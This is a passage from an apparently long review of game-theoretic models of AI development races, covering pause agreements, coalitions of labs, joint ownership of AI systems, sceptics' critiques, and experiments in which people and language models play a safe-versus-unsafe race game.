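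Fearon suggests that a rising state might give away some of the sources of its new strength. In the balance-of-power politics of earlier centuries, a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make compensating gains. A leading developer could similarly give the follower access to its research system. But concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Giving away chips or access to a research system might create the same problem, since the recipient would be a stronger competitor if the agreement later broke down. An alternative is to limit AI-driven research so that the balance of power changes less.

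Power can shift even without any new research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause while their computing power keeps growing. A race is worth 1.0 to each country and a mutual pause is worth 2.5, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring the other. Getting ahead undetected is worth 3.2, more than the pause, so the countries need enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk.

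At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, and enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country about 0.86. Two years later, the follower has many more chips and could catch up in 5.7 months. That leaves less time to discover the cheating, so the necessary monitoring would cost about 1.80, more than the agreement is worth to either side. The cost passes the limit of 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would not keep to the pause out of their own interest. If both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the pause can last 25.5 months.

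Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide two of the values behind them. The dates also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In his main example, a follower that cheats overtakes the paused leader, but after restarting, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first. Few researchers have built bargaining models of AI development, and among recent ones, Gan's comes closest to modeling a negotiation over slowing down. But its players are countries, and they accept or refuse a level of monitoring without negotiating how far each will slow down.

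The commitment problem would be worst if the winner of the race became too powerful for anyone to hold to its promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone would become this powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries, is somewhat more hopeful. It concedes that a credible promise would be difficult if adversaries were confident that the United States would gain such power and want to use it against them, but suggests that if they were unsure, partial reassurance might keep them from attacking first.

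*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests looking at how much the first party to defect improves its chance of winning. By that test, an agreement is more stable if a defector cannot build a large lead before the others respond. An agreement that reduces the risk of catastrophe more is also more stable, because a defector gives up more safety. The follower in the ten-year example, however, would refuse to sign even if it were certain the leader would never defect.

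### Six labs and a coalition of three

With more than two parties, each can hope that the others will slow down instead. Economists have studied this problem in international environmental agreements, which no outside authority can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models of such agreements. In the first, countries decide whether to sign, and the model determines the membership and the terms together. In the second, countries interact repeatedly and can threaten a defector only with punishments they would not later prefer to negotiate away. Both models imply that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

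A small example shows why. Suppose there are six identical labs. Slowing down costs a lab 2.5 and reduces the danger by enough to give every lab, including itself, a benefit of 1. A lab that slows alone loses 1.5, so none will. If several labs form a coalition and all its members slow down, the payoffs are:

| Labs in the coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
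|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – | 5 |

The last column depends on what the remaining members do. If one lab leaves a coalition of three, the other two would lose by slowing down, so they stop slowing down and the lab that left gets nothing. If one leaves a coalition of four, the other three keep slowing down and the lab that left gets 3.

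Only the coalition of three is stable. No member gains by leaving, since it would get 0 instead of 0.5, and no outsider gains by joining, since it would get 1.5 instead of 3. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls these conditions internal and external stability. It also reports that Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis showed in 2006 that in a common type of model, with quadratic benefits and costs, the stable agreement never has more than four members, however many countries there are.

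In the stable outcome, the three coalition members get 0.5 each and the three outsiders get 3 each, a total of 10.5. If all six labs slowed down, each would get 3.5, a total of 21. Every lab would prefer full cooperation to the stable outcome, but each member of a six-lab coalition would do even better by leaving. The labs also have to settle which three will join, and each would rather be an outsider.

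The less labs lose by slowing down, the smaller the stable coalition, so wide participation is easiest to sustain when there is little to gain from it. If a lab loses 1.5 by slowing down, two labs are enough to make it worthwhile. The other four can safely stay out, and together the six labs gain only a third of what they would if all of them slowed down. If a lab loses 5.5, all six are needed and all six join, but each gains only 0.5.

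One possible solution is an agreement that takes effect only if all six labs sign. A lab that refuses would then get 0 instead of 3.5, so each should sign. This works only if the labs can bind themselves not to go ahead without a holdout. Otherwise, the other five would each get 2.5 by going ahead, and the holdout can expect them to do so.

Side payments have a similar weakness. A fourth lab loses 1.5 by joining a coalition of three, while each of the three members gains 1, so they could compensate it and still come out ahead. But once the fourth lab has joined, each original member would do better to leave, so the payment helps only if the original members have already bound themselves to stay.

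AI differs from pollution in ways that could change the result. The example assumes that every lab's restraint is equally useful, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* only the leader's restraint matters. Outsiders may also take customers from labs that slow down. If each outsider took business worth 0.25 from each member, a coalition of three labs would lose by slowing down, so the smallest workable coalition would have four.

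### Who stays outside

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 has six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. The number of signatories is consistent with the theory, since the accord requires no slowdown, but the companies may have had other reasons for signing. Microsoft and the Chinese developers have not joined even this agreement.

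Opponents of a slowdown mention Chinese developers more often than any other outsiders. How much these developers would gain by staying out of an agreement depends on where their progress comes from. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that starts six months behind the leader, when 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this source shrinks as the gap closes, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. In that case, a coalition of leading developers that slowed down would slow the outsiders too. The 81% follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it directly. If Chinese companies depend more on their own research than the model assumes, they would catch up sooner.

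Other outsiders may be harder to identify. A government could run a secret project, and engineers who leave a slowed lab could start a new company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that members limit dangerous research, keep other countries from acquiring the means to build superintelligence, and act against anyone found working towards it. These measures go well beyond the environmental models above, in which outsiders simply enjoy the benefits. A coalition that can penalize outsiders can grow larger, but only if its members are willing to take on the burden of enforcement.

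### Owning one system together

Developers could end the contest by merging their projects, as Armstrong and colleagues suggested, instead of agreeing on separate speeds. Full openness might have a similar effect. In Gan's model, competing labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because no lab can get ahead and each bears all the danger that its research adds. But real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

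Partners in a merged project would still have to decide whose aims the shared AI should serve. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies this problem for two parties who jointly own a machine and disagree about how the world works. He looks for Pareto optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other.

Critch shows that giving each owner's goals a fixed weight, say one half, can leave both owners worse off than they need to be. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see it as red, and Bob is 90% sure that the robot will see it as green.

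If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose instead that when the cake looks red, the robot gives all of it to Alice, and when it looks green, all of it to Bob. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red and Bob is 90% sure it will look green, so each values this policy at 27. A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can't follow this policy, because it would either split the cake every time or favour the same person whatever the colour.

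Critch proves that the optimal policy must use each owner's own beliefs to evaluate how well an action serves that owner, and must shift weight towards the owner who predicted better. After each observation, the machine multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to the observation, then rescales the weights. If the owners share the same beliefs, the weights never change.

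Consider two companies that start with equal weight in a merged project, under an agreement that is in effect a bet about the danger. One thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's tests will reveal serious warning signs, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. If the signs appear, the worried company's weight rises to 80%. If it makes the same forecast for the following year and is right again, its weight rises to 94%. If the tests find nothing in the first year, the confident company's weight rises to 80% instead.

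This turns disagreement about risk, which was an obstacle between separate companies, into a reason to cooperate. In a merged project, both companies can accept a rule that favours caution if warnings appear and speed if they do not, because each expects the evidence to support its view. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) hope that more attractive terms for joint ownership will make countries less likely to race with separate systems. In the cake example, two people who could each get 25 by acting alone would refuse an equal split but accept the bet.

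Only one of them can win the bet, however. The winner gets 30 and the loser gets nothing, which is less in total than the 40 they would get from sharing. The loser would then prefer to leave and take the 25, if that option still existed. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach requires the parties to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. Merged companies would face the commitment problem again, and it would be worse because the contract takes influence away from the partner whose predictions fail. To commit, the partners would have to give up the staff, chips or legal rights that would let either of them restart a separate project.

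Pareto optimality also leaves much to bargain over. As Critch points out, a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other is Pareto optimal too. The companies would still have to agree on their starting weights, and each would have reason to exaggerate how well it could do alone. The theory also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Real companies would first have private test results to exchange, which might resolve some of their disagreement.

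Critch and Russell leave to future work the case where the owners keep some control over the system after building it. That case matters for AI companies because their staff design and run the tests that would decide the bet. A partner that had predicted safe results would gain influence by making the tests easier to pass, so the companies would need someone else to run them.

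## The view that the models do not explain what developers do

The bargaining examples, like most of the earlier games, used invented numbers. Sceptics doubt that real companies resemble the players in these models, or that anyone could tell if they did. They rarely dispute the mathematics.

### Models that fit whatever happens

Outsiders do not know what a frontier developer expects to earn by being first, and nobody has measured how much danger its speed adds. Modellers have to assume both numbers, and quite different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Economists call this an identification problem, because observing the behaviour does not show what caused it.

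In Gan's model, the assumed speed of racing developers fixes only the product of two quantities: how much an early arrival improves a developer's odds, and how much of the total value at stake comes from the prize. In his main case, the prize is worth three times the business that each developer keeps. Developers would race at the same speed if the prize were worth only as much as that business but their odds were twice as sensitive to an early arrival, so someone who observed only the race could not tell the two cases apart.

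A model with two equilibria is even harder to prove wrong. In the middle range of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so neither a race nor a slowdown would count against it.

The economist Robert Sugden, in *Credible Worlds* (2000), describes a common way that theorists reason from a model to the world. They show that a cause produces an effect in the model, observe the same effect in reality, and conclude that the cause is probably at work there too. People often reason this way about AI when they argue that competition makes companies hurry in the models, real companies hurry, and so competition must be the reason. This inference is weak until someone rules out other explanations, such as that a company might hurry to impress investors or to earn revenue sooner.

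In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, the prominent game theorist Rubinstein (2006) compares economic models to fables, which leave out distracting detail so that readers can take a useful lesson from an imaginary situation. He writes that models are "not meant to be testable". On this view, readers can learn from the prisoner's dilemma that well-meaning companies can end up in a race none of them wants, but the model is not evidence about how OpenAI behaves.

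Rubinstein's own data show that people can stray far from an equilibrium. He asked people invited to his lectures, mostly students and faculty, to play a game called the Traveler's Dilemma online. Two players each name an amount from $180 to $300. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named more also gives $5 to the other. Naming a dollar less than the other player always pays better than matching, so the only Nash equilibrium, and the standard theory's prediction, is for both to name $180. Only about 13% did so, while more than half named $300, and the pattern was similar at nine universities in six countries. Rubinstein knew of no game-theoretic model that could explain it. The stakes were low, however, since naming too much costs only $5, and a developer that misjudges its rivals could lose far more.

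Sugden offers modellers a better defence than calling their work a fable. He uses the example of an imaginary city that Thomas Schelling made from coins on a checkerboard. The two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people, and Schelling moves any coin if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Repeating this mild rule produces sharply segregated neighbourhoods. Sugden trusts the result partly because it still holds when the details change, and partly because he finds the city credible, meaning that a place like it could exist given what we know about people.

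By that standard, some results about AI races deserve more trust than others. Adding developers raises the total risk in the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and it usually does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The effect of one company's restraint on its rivals is much less certain, because in Gan's model it depends on the size of the prize. Fear of disaster can slow the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but it makes no difference in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Even agreement between models is not enough, because, as Sugden points out, comparing models only with one another doesn't show whether their results hold in the real world.

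Modellers can also reply that a theory may predict the direction of a change without predicting the outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that greater danger, faster safety work and more patience each favour pacing over racing. Researchers could test for these effects without knowing the exact payoffs, for example by checking whether companies slow down after an alarming incident. But the proof only concerns which patterns are possible. In the middle range, both racing and pacing could remain equilibria after the danger rises, so a company that kept racing would not contradict the proof.

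A modeller cannot treat a model as a fable and also claim that its numbers are precise measurements. Ingrao, in *Models in Economics*, questions how economists can present their subject as a hard science while treating their models as fictional stories. Rubinstein (2026) recalls that even early in his career he never thought of a model as something to calibrate. Gan does calibrate his model, but he describes the numbers as illustrative, so his factor of 33 is better read as part of the model's general lesson than as a forecast.

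### A company is not one player

A payoff table gives each developer a single set of preferences, but a developer's founders, board, investors, staff and cloud providers often want different things. For instance, a cloud provider that rents out chips profits from large training runs even if the founders would rather wait.

Staff and investors wanted different things in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that some of his colleagues publicly supported him while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors themselves had reasons to want both slower and faster development, since slowing down could save billions of dollars in training costs but could also let rivals catch up.

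Groups with perfectly sensible preferences can form a company that has none. Suppose three equally powerful groups rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders** | Pace | Pause | Race |
| **Investors** | Race | Pace | Pause |
| **Staff** | Pause | Race | Pace |

The staff want a complete stop, but if they cannot have one, they would rather stay ahead of careless rivals than slow down halfway. Two of the three groups prefer pacing to pausing, two prefer pausing to racing, and two prefer racing to pacing. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The company therefore has no consistent ranking from which a modeller could derive its payoffs. If the groups vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets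 the order of the votes decides how fast the company goes.

Divided companies are also harder for their rivals to understand. Amodei's method of spreading good practices relies on new recruits telling other companies why they chose Anthropic. The AI blogger thezvi generally likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. The companies they turned down would then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice.

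Modellers can reasonably reply that most companies do not decide strategy by a vote among three equal groups. If the chief executive usually prevails, a modeller can use the chief executive's payoffs. Strong competition may also leave the groups little to argue about. If investors abandon any company that falls behind, founders who want to keep the company alive have to keep up, whatever else they want. Treating a company as a single player is therefore safer in the fierce races these models describe than when the company has room to choose.

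The two sides expect different things. If a company behaves like one player, its pace should follow its competitive position and change little when it replaces its chief executive or sells shares to the public. If its pace changes after such events while its rivals do nothing new, that would support the sceptics. But single decisions are hard to interpret. OpenAI postponed its public share sale to 2027, citing safety and the need for more cooperation between industry and government. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an October opinion article in The American Conservative, suggests that growing losses may have contributed.

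### Disagreement about the danger

In a prisoner's dilemma, the players can agree completely about the danger and still race. Sceptics offer the simpler explanation that the companies going fastest think it is safe enough to do so.

Suppose two companies each get 3 if they pace together. If they race together, each gets 5 if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 80% values the race at 1, while a company that puts it at 10% values the race at 4.5.

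Suppose a government offers to enforce an agreement to pace, with perfect monitoring. If both companies are worried, enforcement can end their prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain 2 by signing. But if only company A is worried, company B would lose 1.5 by signing, so it refuses unless A pays it at least that much. B would refuse even if it fully trusted A to keep its word. Without payment, it would sign only if evidence convinced it that the chance of disaster was above 40%.

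Estimates of the danger vary. Besides the 75% in his main case, Gan cites a forecasting group's 25% estimate that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. They were not all answering the same question, so some of the gap may not be disagreement. David Sacks, the White House adviser who accused Amodei of regulatory capture, told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

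These differences affect whether a race is needed to explain developers' haste. In Gan's model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, waiting a month adds so little safety that developers would put more than half their computing power into research even if they were not competing for the prize. Their impatience for profits and disregard for the danger they pose to one another would be enough to make them hurry. The survey medians are below 11.8%, although Gan notes that an estimate for a full-speed scenario should be higher than one that allows for every possible future.

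The most confident company may also set the pace for everyone. If each of six developers has an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 47% chance that at least one does. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group tends to follow its most optimistic member. Departures could make this worse. According to Asianet Newsable, Sacks thinks that if Amodei cannot show how his company will keep its systems under control, he should "step aside and let someone else lead it". If worried leaders took that advice and worried researchers resigned, the least worried people would be left in charge.

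But incentives may shape what people believe. A leader whose company profits from speed has a reason to believe that speed is safe, so competition could cause some of the disagreement. Incentives may also push worried companies to race to keep up with a confident one. Altman and Elon Musk of xAI both backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, which weakens the sceptics' case. If leaders agree that the industry is going too fast and it still does not slow down, disagreement among them cannot be the whole explanation.

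thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party, which is a good question for separating belief from incentive. If Amodei would say yes, his rivals are holding him back; if not, he disagrees with people who want a pause, and no agreement among companies would change that. In January he said he would prefer a pause if all his competitors joined, but in November he called pausing undesirable, partly because of authoritarian states. thezvi notes two further reasons that would still apply if every rival stopped: the technology's potential benefits and Amodei's belief that companies can build it safely.

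### A slowdown that suits the leaders

Some critics think a slower pace is simply good business for the companies asking for it. One version of this account is Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, and the other is that the leading companies want to form a cartel so that they can compete less with one another.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The leader in any race benefits if everyone has to hold their position. *The American Conservative* adds that strict rules could stop new companies from getting started, and suggests that the real targets may be open models, which anyone can download and run. An agreement with China would help against another set of cheap competitors, including DeepSeek.

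The article's cartel argument is that the leading AI companies can all save money if they slow down together. Training frontier models is extremely expensive, but a company that cuts back alone risks falling behind. The article compares this with the 1930s, when the president of General Electric promoted trade associations to keep prices high and his plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency. It also cites the example of railway companies that lobbied to have their rates published, which made it harder for any of them to undercut the others with secret rebates. Monitoring can help a cartel as well as a safety agreement, because both have to catch members who cheat.

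These critics are suspicious of the companies' talk of a dilemma, but they have a strategic model of their own. Suppose two companies share customers who spend 8 in total, and developing AI slowly costs a company 1 while racing costs 3. If both go at the same speed, they split the revenue equally, so each earns 3 if they go slowly and 1 if they race. If only one races, it takes 7 of the revenue and earns 4, while its rival earns nothing. These payoffs are the same as those in the first table of the opening section, even though this market involves no danger.

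So both accounts are consistent with companies wanting a joint slowdown but not slowing down alone. The accounts differ on how an agreement affects everyone else. If the danger is real, the public also gains, but if it is not, customers wait longer for better products so that the companies can earn more.

In September, Sacks replied to Amodei's first essay on pacing by proposing a test. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that they were only after regulatory capture.

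This test would reveal little about whether the companies are sincere. In both tables of the opening section, a company that slows down while its rival races gets 0, so even a company sincerely worried about safety might wait for an agreement. Sacks anticipates this objection, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI are a duopoly at the frontier, with a lead that they say is growing. That would reduce the threat from other companies, but each of the two would still have to worry about the other. Slowing down would not prove good intentions either. Sacks says that it would be good business, since a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge liability claims and customers prefer predictable products.

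Better evidence would come from what the companies do with a slowdown and which terms they accept:

| Evidence | If safety is the main motive | If profit is the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the money and chips saved | Much of it goes to safety research | Total spending falls and profits rise |
| When companies want more restraint | When safety tests look worse | When competition cuts into profits |
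| How new rules would affect legal liability | The rules add to it | The rules replace it |
| Which developers the rules cover | Those whose models are dangerous | Cheap competitors too, even with weaker models |

There is little public evidence on these points, and it is mixed. Sacks accuses the companies of wanting a regulator's approval to replace product liability. Amodei's second essay, which thezvi quotes at length, argues that companies that comply with AI laws should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. This is some evidence against regulatory capture, but a company risks little by taking a position in an essay before a bill has been proposed.

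Some of the critics' own examples also weaken their case. The American Conservative likens the General Electric plan's exemption for companies with fewer than 50 employees to a rule that applies only to the frontier. But a rule with that exemption would affect a start-up only once it had grown enough to challenge the leaders. That could still protect the leaders, but it is a narrower complaint than saying the rule would crush start-ups. The article's claim that AI companies need relief from their losses fits Anthropic less well than some others, since Karpf reports that Anthropic had two consecutive profitable quarters. And if the purpose were to preserve the current ranking, companies that are behind should object, yet Musk supports Amodei. His support fits a desire to save money, or a real fear of disaster, better than a plan to keep Anthropic in front.

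Whether customers would lose is uncertain too. In Gan's model, a common limit on research frees computing power to serve customers but delays better AI models. Gan's model has no prices, so it cannot show which effect matters more to customers. Gan thinks the model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

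The motives may be mixed. The American Conservative mentions the alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers for the profits. The bootleggers' profits did not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol, and a company can likewise profit from a slowdown that the public needs. Karpf's criticism allows for mixed motives. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter about his article, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He doubts that outside monitors can do for AI what regulators do for banking, because bank regulators have serious government penalties behind them. He objects to letting the industry set its own pace, which could be a mistake even if every executive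 were sincere.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is itself dangerous, because it can encourage developers to neglect safety and help bring a race about. If so, the models in this literature can influence the behavior they describe, since they supply some of the language. Rubinstein similarly thinks that a good model in economic theory can have an enormous influence on the world by changing the culture, even if it is useless for prediction or advice.

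He has some evidence that a formal presentation changes what people choose. In 2004 he asked Israeli students to imagine they were vice-presidents of a company with 196 temporary workers and to recommend how many to keep. Profits were highest if the company kept 100. Some students saw a table of profits for different numbers of workers, and others saw a formula that gave almost the same figures. With the table, 16% of mathematics students and just under half of economics undergraduates chose to maximise profits. With the formula, about three quarters of students did, with no major differences between the groups.

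Rubinstein randomly assigned the two versions to the economics, business and mathematics students, so the difference in results is unlikely to come from differences between the students who saw each version. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI. The students were making an imaginary decision, and many who maximised profits said they expected a real vice-president to lay off fewer people. A closer test would give everyone the same payoffs and information about their rivals, but describe the situation as a race to only half of them.

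Talk of a race, like an unenforced pledge, can change a company's best choice in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs. In an assurance game, if constant talk of a race makes a company trust its rival too little to keep holding back, the company will start racing, and its rival will then have good reason to race too.

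## How people and language models play race games

An experiment avoids the problem of unknown payoffs because the researcher sets them and tells the players what they are. If the players then depart from the theory's prediction, mistaken assumptions about payoffs are much less likely to be the reason.

### A race with known odds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired participants as rival companies in a race based on the model by Han and colleagues. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Choosing Safe moved a company forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half. The small payoffs in each round were the same as in that model's example, where Unsafe always gives the higher payoff.

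Every race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

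The first four columns of figures below show a player's expected earnings if both players make the same choice in every round. The last column shows the share of people's choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
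| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10% risk, two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between these two fixed rules faces an assurance game. At 60%, Safe is the better rule only if the player thinks the rival is at least 68% likely to be safe. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough. Players who weighed the risk correctly should therefore have been much more willing to play Safe at 90% than at 60%.

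People chose Safe about as often at the higher risk as at the lower one, with a difference of only 0.027 standard deviations. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction before collecting the data that the higher risk would make Safe choices more common. With about 240 players, the data can't rule out an effect of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, but theory predicts a far larger one. When players can also copy their rivals, the evolutionary model of this game predicts that Unsafe play will fall from 98% at the lower risk to 2% at the higher, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*. The model fits the human data best with so much noise that a player who meets a strategy earning 50 points more adopts it only 62% of the time.

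Mutual racing is still an equilibrium of the simple game at 90%, but this only weakly supports the theory. The equilibrium requires each player to be almost certain that the rival will be unsafe, and more than 40% of the choices at that level were Safe.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing the results from the other two. Its members chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, so people may distinguish a small danger from a large one, even if they don't distinguish between large and very large dangers. But South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group, and the difference is not statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality and other traits.

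Willingness to take risks did not explain who played Unsafe either. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The correlation between choosing riskier gambles and playing Unsafe in the race was −0.015.

These results raise doubts about models that assume players weigh risk correctly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, firms stop racing once the hazard passes a cutoff. If executives respond to danger as the players in these games did, passing the cutoff might change their behavior little, and alarming new evidence would restrain them less than that model implies.

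### Following the rival

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. A player's opening with Unsafe raised the odds of later Unsafe choices by only about a third, and by less once the analysis accounted for the course of the race.

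Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Two players who have drifted into a fast race will each keep choosing Unsafe after the other does, even if neither is reacting to the other. A regression that gives each pair its own baseline allows for this. For a player who chose Safe in the previous round of a level race, the estimated effect of an unsafe rival on the odds of choosing Unsafe then falls from a factor of 1.9 to 1.3. The lower estimate is just short of statistical significance.

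The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, being a step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and is not significant if the regression leaves out the opening move. After both chose Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

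The experiment also cannot show how much competition increases unsafe behaviour. Every player had a rival and the same prize to win, so there was no group without competition to compare them with.

In this game, a player who starts with Safe and then copies an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and loses the prize, but escapes the setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, this rule is the only equilibrium among the strategies considered in the evolutionary analysis. In a real race, a trailing developer would not escape a catastrophe caused by the leader. The experiment therefore tests whether fear of ruining themselves holds people back, and leaves open whether a danger shared with rivals would do the same.

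### From a £2 prize to a frontier company

The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and nobody could earn a bonus above £5 for the whole session. As in Rubinstein's Traveler's Dilemma, mistakes cost players little, and people might calculate more carefully if they could lose a company. But the players could see their exact risk of a setback and everything their rival had done so far, an advantage no developer has.

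Each player also decided alone, whereas a company's decisions involve people with different interests. The players could not talk, sign a contract or pay each other, and they raced an anonymous rival only once. These restrictions removed the usual means of building trust, so the experiment probably understates how much restraint two companies could arrange if they wanted to.

The instructions may have encouraged racing by describing the game as a technological race in which whoever made the most progress would achieve "technological supremacy". But they also called the faster option UNSAFE, which could have put people off. No group played with neutral wording, so we can't tell which influence was stronger.

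For these reasons, the 56% is a poor estimate of how often companies would cut corners. The tendency to copy a rival is more likely to carry over to companies, because people also copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas unrelated to technology.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models on the two-player race, with each model playing against copies of itself. It compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment.

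| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% | Position in the race, though weakly |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 73% to 83% | Level of risk for the first two, rival's last move for the third |

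GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but unlike people, it hardly responded to its rival's last move. The models also played much more uniformly than people. An algorithm that grouped similar records found eleven patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

Some models responded more to risk than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Those choices give the higher expected earnings when both players behave alike. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest risk, then 72% and 54% as the risk rose. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level.

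It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs 17% of the time. When the researchers framed the same game as a different story, Qwen's share of Unsafe choices changed by up to 34 percentage points. These changes appeared when P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe, but vanished when the researchers swapped the letters, so they probably reflect the prompt more than strategy.

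Instructions had an even larger effect on the stronger models. Describing a company's executive as risk-loving instead of risk-averse raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk made no difference to Unsafe play. Someone using language models to predict how executives would behave could therefore get very different answers by changing one sentence of the prompt.

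The study also ran races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither language model showed the steady rise in unsafe choices that Han and colleagues' models suggest. The results are only weak evidence against those models, because there were just ten races for each combination of language model, risk level and group size, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

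### Whether new rules help

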